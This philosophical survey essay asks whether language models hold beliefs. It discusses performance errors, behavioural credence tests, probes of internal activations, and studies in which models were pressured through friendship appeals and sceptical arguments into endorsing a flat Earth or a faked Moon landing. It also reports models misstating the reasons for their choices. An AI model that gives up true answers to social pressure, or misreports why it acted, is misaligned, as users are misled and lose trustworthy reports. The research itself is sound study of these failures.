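
Survey researchers often attribute changes in people's answers to measurement error. People who think language models have beliefs can similarly attribute a model's contradictions to performance errors. A performance error is a failure to show a capacity or belief that one has, caused by something outside that capacity or belief. This explanation is sometimes right, but anyone can offer it for any contradiction, so it needs a test.

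### Competence and performance

In 1965, the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what speakers know about their language, from performance, how they use it on a particular occasion. English speakers easily understand "The bridge that the lorry crossed collapsed." The same grammar allows "The bridge that the lorry that the driver hired crossed collapsed", but most readers get lost in it. The usual explanation is that they know the rule but run out of short-term memory. With time and a pencil, they can work out what the sentence means.

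Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define performance and competence without assuming that a machine has humanlike knowledge. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard of success on a task. Competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Either can occur without the other. For example, a student can pass an exam by cheating, or fail one through nerves despite being well prepared. Millière and Rathkopf criticise researchers for being quick to explain away a model's successes while usually taking its failures at face value.

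### Cohen's defence of human reasoning

Starting in the early 1970s, Amos Tversky, Daniel Kahneman and other psychologists reported that people make systematic mistakes in reasoning. In a famous example, people read a description of Linda, an outspoken former philosophy student, and judge that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This breaks a rule of probability, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. *Reason and Rationality* describes the pessimistic interpretation of such results, on which ordinary people lack the competence for many kinds of reasoning and rely on simple shortcuts that cause mistakes.

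In *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?*, first published in 1981, the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued that no experiment could show that people are irrational. We arrive at rules of good reasoning by adjusting our intuitions about particular inferences and our general rules until they agree, a process called reflective equilibrium. Cohen thought that a theory of people's reasoning competence comes from the same intuitions, much as a grammar comes from speakers' sense of which sentences are acceptable, so the two theories can't conflict. On his view, when people seem to reason badly, they must have made a performance error or lacked some mathematical training, or else the experimenter has judged them by the wrong rule. For instance, the people tested might have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist.

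The philosopher Stephen Stich replied that people's considered intuitions can support bad rules. Some gamblers, even after careful thought, find it obvious that a long run of red makes black more likely. If good reasoning is whatever fits people's own intuitions, these gamblers are reasoning well, which is absurd. But if good reasoning must also fit probability theory and the record of roulette wheels, people's competence could fall short of it. Stein, in *Without Good Reason*, concludes that whether humans are rational is an empirical question.

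If every contradiction in a model were called a performance error, no contradiction could count as evidence against the model having beliefs. Even a machine that answers by tossing a coin could be credited with firm beliefs, with its contradictions explained away as performance errors.

### When to accept the excuse

A reasonable rule is that an error counts as a performance error only if there is independent evidence of its cause and removing that cause restores the answer. Suppose the haulage firm's assistant says in conversation that the bridge is safe, but picks "A. Unsafe" over "B. Safe" on a form. The dispatcher suspects that it favours whichever option comes first. He finds that it also picks A too often on unrelated forms, and that it picks "Safe" when he swaps the order. He can then count the original answer as a performance error. If he had only that one answer, he would be guessing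 that the form caused it.

Different causes call for different interventions.

| Suspected cause | How to remove it | Evidence of an underlying belief |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of words | Lower the temperature | The same answer to many wordings |
| Answer format | Let the assistant answer freely | Free answers that agree with one another |
| Misread wording | Define the unclear term | Agreement once the term has one meaning |
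| Too little reasoning | Allow more reasoning | The same conclusion each time |
| Deference to the user | Take away the pressure | The original answer returns |

If the answers keep varying after all of these interventions, the assistant most likely has no view, though a cause that nobody thought of could remain. We use the rule to decide when to accept an excuse, and a critic who wants to show that the belief is missing has to rule out the plausible excuses.

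A low temperature can make even a slight leaning look like a fixed opinion, so the dispatcher should also vary the wording. If the assistant believes the bridge is safe, it should give the same answer to ten equivalent wordings. The coin-tossing machine would do that only about once in 500 attempts.

The format of a test can affect how much a model appears to know. Millière and Rathkopf describe work by Hu and Frank, who asked models which of two sentences was better English, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", and told them to answer 1 or 2. Hu and Frank also compared the probabilities that the models gave to the two sentences, and these often showed better grammar than the explicit answers did. Stating a judgement about grammar is a separate skill from having the grammar. Similarly, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a model without post-training may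 fail a test because it can't answer in the required format, yet give the right completion a higher probability than the wrong ones.

More reasoning can make a model's answers more accurate and more consistent. On *BIS Reasoning 1.0* (2025), a Japanese-language test of logical arguments whose conclusions clash with common beliefs, GPT-5-nano scored 69% with minimal reasoning and 99% with a medium amount, so the lower score didn't show that the model couldn't follow the arguments. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) found that models' conclusions depended less on the order in which they saw the evidence when they reasoned in writing.

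However, reasoning may create a view instead of revealing one. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) estimated agents' beliefs from their internal activity before and after they reasoned. Reasoning made their actions fit the estimated beliefs better but made those beliefs less definite, so it didn't just help the agents act on fixed beliefs. The dispatcher can check for this by asking the same questions about a bridge that doesn't exist, as survey researchers once asked about an imaginary law. If more reasoning makes the assistant's answers just as consistent about that bridge, consistency after reasoning is poor evidence that it had a view beforehand.

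Some performance errors have causes inside the network. Millière and Rathkopf describe small models trained to add numbers on a clock face, in which memorised answers interfered with a general method of addition. By analogy, an assistant might store what the inspection report says but also tend to associate old bridges with collapse. No change to the prompt is certain to separate the two, so researchers would have to intervene on the network itself.

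### Giving people and models the same conditions

It would be unfair for critics to apply the rule only to machines. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experiment in which people beat language models at matching subjects and verbs across nested clauses, like those in the sentence about the hired lorry. The people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models got none of these. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than people had faced.

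It isn't always obvious which conditions are the same. Webb and colleagues found that models could match people on puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" Lewis and Mitchell then scrambled the alphabet, and the models did worse. Webb and colleagues replied that the new puzzles require counting positions in the alphabet, which models do badly without a tool for running code. People also have to keep track of positions, but they can look back at the scrambled alphabet. Millière and Rathkopf ask whether the failure comes from the parts of the system that produce its successes. If it comes from elsewhere, for example from poor counting, it isn't evidence against the capacity to see analogies.

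This criterion is harder to apply to belief because philosophers disagree about which parts matter. Representationalists can treat everything between the stored belief and the answer as external to the belief. Dispositionalists count readiness to give the answer as part of believing it, so they can excuse a failure only when other things aren't equal.

*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) asks why we should discount people's performance errors but not those of models. It also raises the possibility that the gap between human competence and performance is smaller than linguists have assumed, in which case people's errors should count against them too. Either way, we shouldn't compare a model's worst answers with an idealised picture of what people know.

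### Questions with no wrong answer

Inconsistency is particularly hard to separate from lack of ability. A model that favours a wrong answer before reasoning and the right one afterwards may only have solved the problem. Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, avoided this by writing multiple-choice questions on which every option is correct. They then tested whether a model's belief stayed the same as its context grew. That stability matters to anyone who reads a model's written reasoning as a record of how it reached its answer.

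Suppose all three bridges could carry the lorry and the dispatcher asks the assistant to choose one. If the assistant favours the northern bridge, writes a paragraph about the choice and then favours the southern one, it can't have been correcting a mistake, because either bridge would do. This design also lets researchers separate failures of reasoning from biases, such as a preference for a particular option.

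Tsujimura and colleagues found that size alone didn't make models more consistent. Further pretraining on code and mathematics did, but models trained this way also made more logical errors. They conclude that consistent beliefs and superficial consistency don't necessarily go together. If so, a model's poor score on a logic test is weak evidence that its beliefs are unstable.

Questions with several acceptable answers can mislead studies of belief, because an assistant can change its answer without contradicting itself. An assistant that knows all three bridges are strong enough can choose the northern one now and the southern one later, just as a person asked for any prime number might name different ones on different occasions. The change is inconsistent only if the assistant had settled on its first choice or gave a reason that rules out the second.

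### Arguing models out of the obvious

Deference to users is a popular explanation of why models change their answers, and human raters may encourage it in post-training by preferring agreeable replies. Its effects can be large. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took questions that models had answered correctly every time and added misleading context, such as a claim that the model's peers agreed on another answer. Accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%. Models kept their correct answers more often when they had also answered related questions coherently.

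Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tested whether any beliefs survive sustained pressure. They define core beliefs as those on which so many others depend that people protect them even when they can't answer an argument against them. The researchers presented models with five falsehoods: the Earth is flat, the Moon landing was fake, evolution is false, Barcelona is the capital of Spain, and 2 + 2 = 5. Once a model had rejected a claim, they pressured the model in a branching dialogue, in which their next move could depend on its last reply.

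They argued that the model had no real knowledge, appealed to friendship and trust, exploited its earlier concessions, or criticised its way of arguing, but never offered evidence about the Earth or the Moon. A model counted as giving way if it endorsed the falsehood or openly suspended judgement, but not if it only admitted that it wasn't certain.

Eight models available in October 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4, all gave in, typically within three to eight turns. Appeals to friendship and trust were enough to persuade them. After agreeing that the Earth is flat, GPT-4o described a sun that circles overhead like a lamp.

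Sokol and colleagues tested eight successor models in February 2026. According to their supplement, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 at first held out on all five claims. GPT-5.2 never gave way in 65 turns, while the smaller GPT-5-mini gave way on all five claims. GPT-5.2 offered to assume a flat Earth for the sake of argument but wouldn't affirm it, Opus 4.6 described the manipulation step by step, and Sonnet 4.5 ended the conversation.

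The researchers then tried a sceptical argument on the resistant models. They argued that a model has learned everything from its training data and can't check that data without relying on what it learned from it, so it has no grounds for rejecting any particular claim. Some models accepted this and withdrew their original answer. Others gave in only after the researchers criticised the models' way of arguing, but every model gave way at some point.

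Sokol and colleagues also told GPT-5.2 to be friendly and then challenged it about the Moon landing. After a long exchange, it said that it had no justified credence that the landing happened, and offered 50% if it had to give a number. They suggest that the model's earlier resistance was a rhetorical tool rather than a sign of a stable view of the world, since people usually keep their core beliefs when their manner changes. But they tried this with only one model and one claim, and their challenges included philosophical arguments and personal attacks. GPT-5.2 eventually gave way to that sort of challenge without the friendly instruction, so the test can't show how much the friendliness contributed.

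The main results also don't show how often models give way, only that they can. The researchers ran each dialogue five times, with up to 20 turns per run, and counted a model as giving way if it did so in any run. If a model had an independent 1% chance of slipping at each turn, it would slip at least once over the full 100 turns about 63% of the time. The turns of a real dialogue aren't independent, but the calculation shows that a model that rarely slips can still be counted as giving way. Sokol and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure frequency and didn't put people through the same dialogues. They conclude only that models didn't always protect these beliefs, which leaves open whether models have other core beliefs.

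### Lost, concealed or never held

A model that changes its answer under pressure may have lost its belief, may be hiding it, or may never have had it. Starting a new conversation doesn't help to decide between these explanations, because the model's weights haven't changed and the original answer will usually come back whether the pressure altered a belief or only hid it. To apply the rule properly, the researcher has to remove the pressure within the same conversation.

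To check whether a model still has a belief, it is better to set a task that depends on the belief without mentioning it than to tell the model "I was only testing you", which a deferential model could take as a hint about which answer the user now wants. After a model has agreed that the Earth is flat, the researcher could ask it to plan a phone call between London and Sydney, and then to explain why one caller will be in the dark. If it relies on a round Earth, it probably still believes the Earth is round. If it reasons from a flat Earth in every task, even where this makes its answers useless, it may have lost that belief for the rest of the conversation. GPT-4o's description of the circling sun doesn't show whether it had lost the belief, because a model that was playing along would have written the same thing.

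The remaining possibility is that the model had no belief to lose. *Do Large Language Models Defend Their Beliefs Consistently?* proposes the useful standard that a model, however deferential overall, shouldn't give way more often when it is confident than when it is unsure. A believer might occasionally give way on anything out of deference, but it should be harder to talk out of its answer about Madrid than its answer about the population of a village it has barely heard of. If a model gave up both equally easily, its answer about Madrid would look like a default that any pressure could change. Sokol and colleagues tested only well-established claims, so they can't make this comparison.

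Suspending judgement is also different from believing the opposite. David Hume wrote that after a few hours of dinner, backgammon and good company, his own sceptical conclusions seemed cold and ridiculous. A student who can't answer the sceptic may say she doesn't know whether she has hands, but still use them to pick up her bag. Sokol and colleagues reply that when their models gave way, none took the easier course of keeping the belief while admitting that it couldn't answer the argument. That is a weakness, but it may lie in how the models handle philosophical arguments rather than in their belief that the Moon landing happened.

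The best evidence of concealment in the study comes from Gemini 3 Pro. After it stated flatly that evolution is false, the user demanded that it repeat this without caveats. Instead, it withdrew the statement, said it had been trying to go along with the user's framework, and cited genetic and fossil evidence. A model's account of its own motives is only more text, so it proves little. But the user had increased the pressure without supplying new evidence, and if pressure had destroyed the model's belief in evolution, more pressure would be unlikely to restore it.

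## Testing for belief by behaviour across prompts

If a single bad answer can be a performance error, we can look for the belief behind it in the model's other answers. Interpretationists think the whole pattern of behaviour determines whether a model has a belief, and most of their opponents accept behaviour as evidence. Both sides still need to know which patterns indicate belief.

### The same answer to every wording

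On the simplest criterion, the haulage firm's assistant believes that the bridge is safe if it gives that answer however the dispatcher words the question. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, tested a variant of this idea by putting an irrelevant sentence before each question, such as a remark about tourists at a castle before a sum about visitors to Buckingham Palace, and measuring how much a model's answers shifted. On arithmetic word problems, this method rated correct answers as more stable than wrong ones about 92% of the time, compared with 84% for a method based on agreement between paraphrases. On school statistics questions, the figures were only 60% and 55%.

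Stability can therefore be a useful sign that an answer is right. But Wu and colleagues judged their measure by how well it picked out correct answers, and a model's beliefs can be false. For example, a model that firmly believed a popular myth would repeat it in every context.

Giving the same answer to every paraphrase isn't sufficient for belief. A program that prints "yes" whenever a question contains the word "bridge" would pass the test, but it would also say yes when asked whether the bridge was about to collapse. Real models can have a milder version of this fault. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) studied models that simulate people's opinions. In every model tested, the sum of the figures for "true" and "false" differed from one by more than the answers changed under paraphrase, so a test using only paraphrases would have missed the larger inconsistency.

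Belief also doesn't require the same answer to every wording. An assistant with a steady credence of 0.7 that says yes 70% of the time would give the same answer to ten wordings only about 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰ + 0.3¹⁰).

A better test uses questions that call for different answers and checks whether one belief can explain all the answers. Someone who is 70% sure that a bridge will hold should call it "probably safe", accept a bet at good odds that it will hold, and refuse to send a school bus across if the rules require 95% certainty.

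### One hidden number for each case

Smolin and Wilder turned this idea into an experiment. They suppose that, for each case, a model has a hidden number *z* between 0 and 1, which is its degree of belief in some claim about that case. They infer *z* from some of the model's answers and use it to predict the others. For yes-or-no decisions, they connect the two with the formula

logit Pr(*a* = 1 | *z*) = α + β·logit(*z*).

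The left side concerns the probability that the model chooses yes (*a* = 1), given its hidden belief *z*. The logit of a probability *p* is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the logarithm of its odds. It is 0 when *p* is one half, positive above that and negative below. α and β depend only on the question, so they stay the same from case to case. β measures how sharply the choice responds to the belief. The model is equally likely to say yes or no when logit(*z*) = −α/β, and this value of *z* is the threshold.

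Smolin and Wilder assume that when a prompt asks directly for a probability, the model's answer varies randomly around *z*, which puts *z* on the scale of a probability. They also assume that *z* accounts for every connection between a model's answers about a case, so any remaining variation in one answer is unrelated to the variation in the others.

Without restrictions like these, *z* could mean anything. A number between 0 and 1 can have as many decimal places as we like, so its digits could serve as a code. Thirteen yes-or-no questions have 8,192 possible sets of answers, and the first four digits of *z* could specify which set the model gave. Any behaviour, including that of the coin-tossing machine, would then fit some value of *z*. Interpretationists face the same problem, because they could explain any behaviour by ascribing bizarre enough beliefs and desires.

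Smolin and Wilder rule out such codes by requiring β to be positive, so that a stronger belief always makes yes more likely. An assistant that accepted a bet on the bridge when *z* was 0.3 or 0.7 but refused it at 0.5 would not fit their formula.

### Working out *z* for one bridge

Suppose earlier cases have shown that β is 2 for each of the dispatcher's questions and that the assistant uses the thresholds it is given. In one conversation, the dispatcher tells it to approve a crossing if the bridge is at least 50% likely to hold, and it approves. In another, he sets the threshold at 80%, and it refuses.

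With β = 2, the odds that the assistant says yes are (odds of *z* / odds of the threshold)². If *z* is 0.5, its odds are 1, and the odds of an 80% threshold are 4, so the odds of a yes are (1/4)² = 1/16. The probability of a yes is therefore about 6%, and the probability of a no about 94%. For simplicity, suppose that *z* can only be 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, and that the dispatcher initially considers the three equally likely.

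| Hidden belief *z* | Approves at 50% | Refuses at 80% | Does both | Would accept a 2-to-1 bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6% | 99.6% | 6% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 94% | 47% | 80% |
| 0.8 | 94% | 50% | 47% | 98% |

To find the probability of each value of *z* after the two answers, he divides each figure in the fourth column by the column's total. The total is already 100%, so the figures stay the same. The average value of *z* is about 0.62.

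The dispatcher can now predict an answer he hasn't seen. A 2-to-1 bet on the bridge is worth taking at any credence above one third, and he should expect the assistant to accept it with probability 0.06 × 20% + 0.47 × 80% + 0.47 × 98%, or about 85%. A single refusal would be weak evidence against his model, but if the assistant kept refusing such bets on similar bridges, he would have to conclude that it responds to bets differently than he assumed or that no single belief explains its choices. The real method works the same way but allows every value of *z* between 0 and 1 and estimates from the data which values are common.

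### What Smolin and Wilder found

Smolin and Wilder used 500 cases from each of three domains. In the first, the models judged from a patient's profile whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, they read transcripts of Werewolf, a party game in which players try to identify a hidden enemy, and judged whether a particular player was a werewolf. In the third, they predicted which of two versions of a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

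Each model answered sixteen prompts per case. Three asked how likely the claim was, as a number, a range or a phrase such as "somewhat likely". One asked for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other twelve combined four probability thresholds with three ways of presenting them. For example, a prompt could tell the model to screen if the chance of disease was at least 33.3%, say that missing a sick patient was twice as bad as a false alarm, or offer a bet that won two points or lost one. Anyone who cares only about the expected result should make the same decision in all three.

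They fitted α and β on four-fifths of the cases and tested the predictions on the rest. Their main measure, concordance, is the share of pairs of cases that the predictions ordered correctly, counting only pairs where the model's actual responses differed. Random guessing scores 0.5. For the strongest of the nine models, concordance was about 0.8 to 0.95, whether *z* came from the probability reports and predicted the decisions or the other way round. Weaker models scored well below this.

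Giving each case two hidden numbers instead of one didn't noticeably improve the predictions. A second number should have helped if the models used one set of beliefs to state probabilities and another to make decisions, so this is some evidence against fragmentation in these tasks.

The formula also worked for questions and subjects it hadn't been fitted to. Smolin and Wilder fitted it to two of the three ways of presenting a decision and predicted the answers for the third, and did the same with the three domains. Predictions for the strongest models remained accurate even when both the presentation and the domain were new, while predictions for weaker models became much worse. This is harder to dismiss than the main result, because a statistical summary of one kind of answer would not be expected to predict another kind.

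For the best models, a single stated probability recovered more than 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers, measured as the improvement over chance. For example, if the other answers gave a concordance of 0.90 and the stated probability alone gave 0.87, where chance is 0.50, it would have recovered 0.37 ÷ 0.40, or about 93%. This partly answers Keeling and Street's doubts about taking stated numbers as credences, because in these models the numbers do help to predict decisions. Matta and colleagues found that stated confidence was a poor guide to whether a model's answers were right, but a belief can guide decisions and still be false.

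The thresholds also help explain conflicts between a model's words and its choices. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision framed differently. Suppose a model accepts a 2-to-1 bet only when the probability is above 70%, though the correct threshold is one third. It will give an event a 60% probability and refuse the bet, but accept a similar bet on an event it considers 80% likely. Its choices depend predictably on its belief, though not in the way its instructions require. These framing effects had largely disappeared in the strongest models.

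Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 each write five pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases per domain, and sampled five reported probabilities after each piece. About half of the variation in these probabilities was associated with the reasoning already written. Answers generally predicted one another better when they followed the same reasoning, but answers that followed different reasoning were still useful predictors. The models seem to bring part of a belief from training and form the rest as they reason. A test that uses a fresh conversation for each question will therefore count some real changes of mind as noise.

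A model can have high concordance even if its answers vary a good deal, because concordance depends partly on how easy the cases are to tell apart. Any model that uses age and blood pressure will rank an elderly patient with hypertension above a healthy young one, even if its answers about someone in between are inconsistent. Smolin and Wilder also left out cases where they couldn't read all sixteen answers. This removed 37% of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B, so its scores may be too high.

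### When words and choices come apart

Earlier experiments were less encouraging. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, measured how confident seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were about future events. They then told the models to bet on those events in line with their beliefs, at a forecasting site's odds. A model that gives an event a 60% chance should bet against it if the odds imply 75%. Each model bet on the side its measured confidence favoured at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models often chose the wrong side in most of their bets.

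The bets were not random, since models mostly chose the same side whether the prompt told them to maximise their money or a function of it that discourages large risks. They may have been backing the outcome they considered more likely instead of the one the market underpriced. If so, they had beliefs about the events but misunderstood how to bet on them. Pal and colleagues first checked that models could bet sensibly on a fair coin, and most could, but that check wouldn't have revealed this mistake because neither side of a fair coin is more likely.

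The other two experiments didn't involve bets. Models that could look up an answer with a search tool were only moderately more likely to use it when their confidence was low. When a user told them they were wrong, they were only moderately more likely to keep the answers they were confident in. A model's calibration, meaning how well its confidence matches how often it is right, was a weak predictor of whether it acted on that confidence. The average correlation was 0.17.

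Smolin and Wilder mostly used newer models, which may explain part of the difference. Their prompts also supplied the facts of each case, whereas a model forecasting the news has to form its opinion from memory, and may recall different things when it states a probability and when it bets. The problem persists in some settings, though. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models' stated confidence was often informative, but that they kept answering questions when heavy penalties for mistakes made abstaining better.

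*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* provides a stricter way to compare stated beliefs with actions, without assuming anything specific about what the model wants. Its first condition is that if a stated probability is the belief behind a decision, the decision should provide no further information about the truth. Suppose a model says each of 100 bridges has a 30% chance of being faulty, but closes half of them. If the closed bridges turn out to be faulty far more often than the open ones, the model must have responded to something that its stated 30% left out. The second condition is that as the stated probability of a fault rises, the model should shift towards actions that are better if there is a fault.

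The researchers applied both conditions to four medical diagnosis tasks, using GPT-5 with minimal and high reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. The models could make the diagnosis, rule it out or decline to decide. All sixteen combinations of model and task violated the first condition. But knowing the decision as well as the stated probability improved predictions of the true diagnosis by only about 5% or 6% on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, compared with 15% for Llama. Only one combination, Llama diagnosing feverish children, clearly violated the second condition, although for six of the others the evidence of a steady shift was weak.

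A machine that chose actions and stated probabilities at random would satisfy the first condition, because its choices would contain no information. Satisfying both conditions shows that some nearly rational agent with the stated beliefs could have behaved the same way. The paper describes this as "closer to failing to falsify the belief report" than to proving it.

### Claimed reasons and actual reasons

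Researchers can also ask a model why it made a choice, and its explanation may be wrong even when the choice is predictable. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had models choose between two drugs, policies or pieces of software. Each option had four attributes, such as a drug's efficacy and safety, rated low, medium or high, and neither option was better on all four. They also had the models name the attribute that mattered most to their choice.

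Freedman and Toni used 400 problems per subject to estimate how much weight each model gave to each attribute. These weights predicted 80.4% of the choices on new problems. But the attribute the model named matched the attribute that was decisive according to the weights only 61.0% of the time, compared with 25% for a random pick. Some of the mismatches were in close cases, and disagreement fell to 11% when the decisive attribute clearly outweighed the rest.

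The researchers then removed attributes to see which ones affected the choice. In 314 cases where the two methods disagreed, removing the attribute identified by the weights changed the choice 59% of the time, compared with 36% for the attribute the model had named. The weights were usually a better indicator of what drove the decision than the model's own account.

Freedman and Toni describe the models as having "superficial belief", a weak and local version of the pattern of dispositions that Schwitzgebel requires. One could object that the weights reflect what a model values in a drug more than what it believes about the world. In any case, a wrong explanation is poor evidence against belief. People also give mistaken reasons for their choices, as when they justify choosing a face they had rejected. A mistaken explanation suggests that the model has a false belief about itself, or no belief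 about itself, but it can still have a true belief about which drug is safer.

### Whether choosing an option is an action

These experiments count a written choice as an action, but writing "Option A" may not be much like doing something. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that writing gives a model enough ways to act, since a person who could act only by writing could still have beliefs. They cite experiments in which models played bargaining games and adjusted their offers after playing the other side. They also point to coding agents, which break a job into steps, write code, run tests and change their plans when a test fails. It is natural to explain an agent's next step by what it thinks is wrong with the code.

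Even so, they conclude that the evidence does not settle whether models are reliably disposed to act on beliefs and desires. An agent gets its goals from the user and usually starts each session with no memory of the last. Training, instructions and prompts may also leave it with a patchwork of tendencies rather than a unified set of goals.

The first two points are weak reasons to deny that a model has beliefs. A lorry driver gets his destination from the dispatcher but relies on his own beliefs about the roads. A belief that lasts for one session could still guide everything the agent does in it. The patchwork is a more serious problem, because interpretationists infer beliefs and desires together. If the assistant's goals change with the wording, a change in its choices may be no evidence of what it believes.

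Smolin and Wilder's experiments partly avoid this problem by stating the goal in the prompt, for example by saying how much worse it is to miss a sick patient than to raise a false alarm. GPT-5.6 Terra's thresholds were close to those its instructions implied, so its goals seem to have been stable enough for an observer to infer its beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein's question about how changes to the prompt affect a model's strategy in games remains open, because the models in the Werewolf experiment judged transcripts of other players' games and made one decision at a time.

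### Limits of the behavioural test

The method covers only claims that are either true or false. A single number can represent the assistant's belief that the bridge is safe, but not its opinion about which of six faults the bridge has, how long a repair will take, or what the inspector meant. Each of these would need several numbers and new rules connecting them to behaviour, and looser rules again risk producing a code that can fit anything.

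The test also covers only isolated decisions. An agent that spends hours on a task has to update its beliefs as it learns more, and its later choices depend on its earlier ones. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* found that several leading models became more overconfident about succeeding as they worked through multi-step tasks. A model could therefore look coherent across sixteen separate prompts and still lose track of its situation during a long task.

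Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that models have beliefs. For example, a short program could calculate a patient's risk from age and blood pressure, report that risk when a prompt asks for a probability, and compare it with a threshold when a prompt asks for a decision. That one number would predict the program's answers almost perfectly, but few people would say the program believes the patient is ill.

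An interpretationist can reply that a description of the program's rules predicts its answers just as well without mentioning beliefs, as it does for ELIZA. A representationalist would want to know what happens inside each system, which no set of answers can fully reveal.

Consistent pretence causes a similar problem. Suppose the assistant has learned to overstate the safety of one county's bridges. If its stated probabilities, bets and routes all reflect the same exaggeration, *z* will measure the exaggerated figure, and the dispatcher will attribute to the assistant a coherent belief it may not have.

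## Looking for belief in a model's internal states

The dispatcher can't tell a belief from a consistent pretence by reading the assistant's answers. If the assistant contradicts itself about a bridge, he also can't tell whether it has a settled opinion that its answers fail to express. Researchers can look for such an opinion inside an open model, because they can record every number it computes. If they found an internal state that stayed the same while the answers changed, representationalists in particular would have reason to attribute the contradictions to faulty performance rather than a lack of belief.

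### How to train and read a probe

Each layer of a network turns every token into a new list of numbers, often thousands long, called an activation. Researchers usually record the activation of a statement's last token, because information flows only forwards through the text. In "The bridge is safe", only the activation for "safe" can reflect the whole sentence.

To train a probe, researchers collect statements they know to be true or false, run each one through the model, and store the resulting activation with the correct label. The probe receives only the activation, not the text. The simplest kind of probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the total to a figure between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights until the figure is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones.

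Suppose activations contained only two numbers, and training produced weights of 1.5 and 0.5 and a constant of −1. A statement with the activation (2, −1) would get a total of 1.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−1) − 1 = 1.5, which the usual conversion, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), turns into a probability of 0.82. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, which researchers call a truth direction. The further a statement's activation lies in that direction, the higher the probability the probe assigns to the statement being true.

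In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether the pattern a probe finds comes from the model or from the probe itself. They replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, with random numbers and trained probes on the scrambled network. These probes ranked a true statement about animals above a false one only 50% to 58% of the time, where chance is 50%. Probes trained on the real network did so every time, so the information came from the model.

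A probe reading of 0.82 isn't necessarily the model's credence. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, compare a probe to someone whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market. This person could make excellent forecasts by reversing the uncle's predictions. The forecasts would depend entirely on the uncle's advice but wouldn't be his opinions.

### Four conditions on a belief-like state

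Herrmann and Levinstein took up the question of what more a probe has to find in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*. They require four things of an internal state, each of which it can have to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy:** readings should mostly be true on subjects where we expect the model to have true beliefs.
- **Coherence:** readings should roughly obey logic and probability, extend to combinations of claims, and stay the same under paraphrase.
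- **Uniformity:** one method of reading should work across subjects, from cities to arithmetic.
- **Use:** the model should rely on the state, in the way a believer relies on a belief, when it produces text.

They give three reasons for requiring coherence. First, theories of rational belief require it, and a state that helps explain a model's success should roughly fit those theories. Second, measurement requires it, since nobody would trust an instrument whose reading for "Paris is in France and Proust was French" changed when someone swapped the two halves. Third, coherence lets us treat the model as seeing the world in roughly one way. If the readings for "Seven is larger than two" and "Two is smaller than or equal to seven" were far apart, we wouldn't know what the model believed.

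Herrmann and Levinstein look inside models partly because they think behaviour provides too little evidence of belief. A researcher can't pay a model for accurate forecasts, and in 2024 they doubted that behaviour alone would reveal stable beliefs. Smolin and Wilder later predicted decisions from a single inferred number, which weakens this reason for looking inside. The possibility that a model consistently acts as if it held beliefs it doesn't have is still a good reason to do so.

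### Why no condition is enough by itself

Two failures lie behind the four conditions. They concern models that are now history, but the lessons about method still hold.

In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on labelled statements about subjects such as animals, cities and chemical elements, and tested each probe on a subject left out of its training. Levinstein and Herrmann repeated this with LLaMA 30b, an early Meta model, and the probes correctly classified over 80% of a set of scientific statements. On negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", the probes' accuracy fell to roughly 40%. It reached only 50–60% when the training included negated statements about another subject.

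A probe that ignored "not" would have scored under 20%, because it would have got the negation wrong whenever it got the original statement right. These probes did better, but they had clearly learned something other than truth. A program trained on photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand can make the same kind of mistake by learning to recognise grass. Adding negated sentences to the training fixes one such mistake, but a probe may still learn "commonly believed" or "true and easy to check online" instead of "true", because these may coincide on every statement that researchers can label with confidence.

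Collin Burns and colleagues had already found a way to do without labels in 2022, by using coherence itself as the training signal. They gave the probe pairs of opposite statements, such as "The bridge is safe" and "The bridge is not safe". If its readings for the two are *p* and *q*, the probe has to make this penalty as small as possible:

(1 − *p* − *q*)² + min(*p*, *q*)²

The first term is zero when the readings add up to 1, as probabilities of opposite claims should. The second stops the probe from giving 0.5 for every claim, but it also distorts the readings. A probe that gives 0.6 and 0.4 gets a penalty of 0.16, while one that gives 0.99 and 0.01 gets a penalty of 0.0001, so training pushes a moderate credence towards certainty. At best, the method can detect outright beliefs rather than degrees of confidence.

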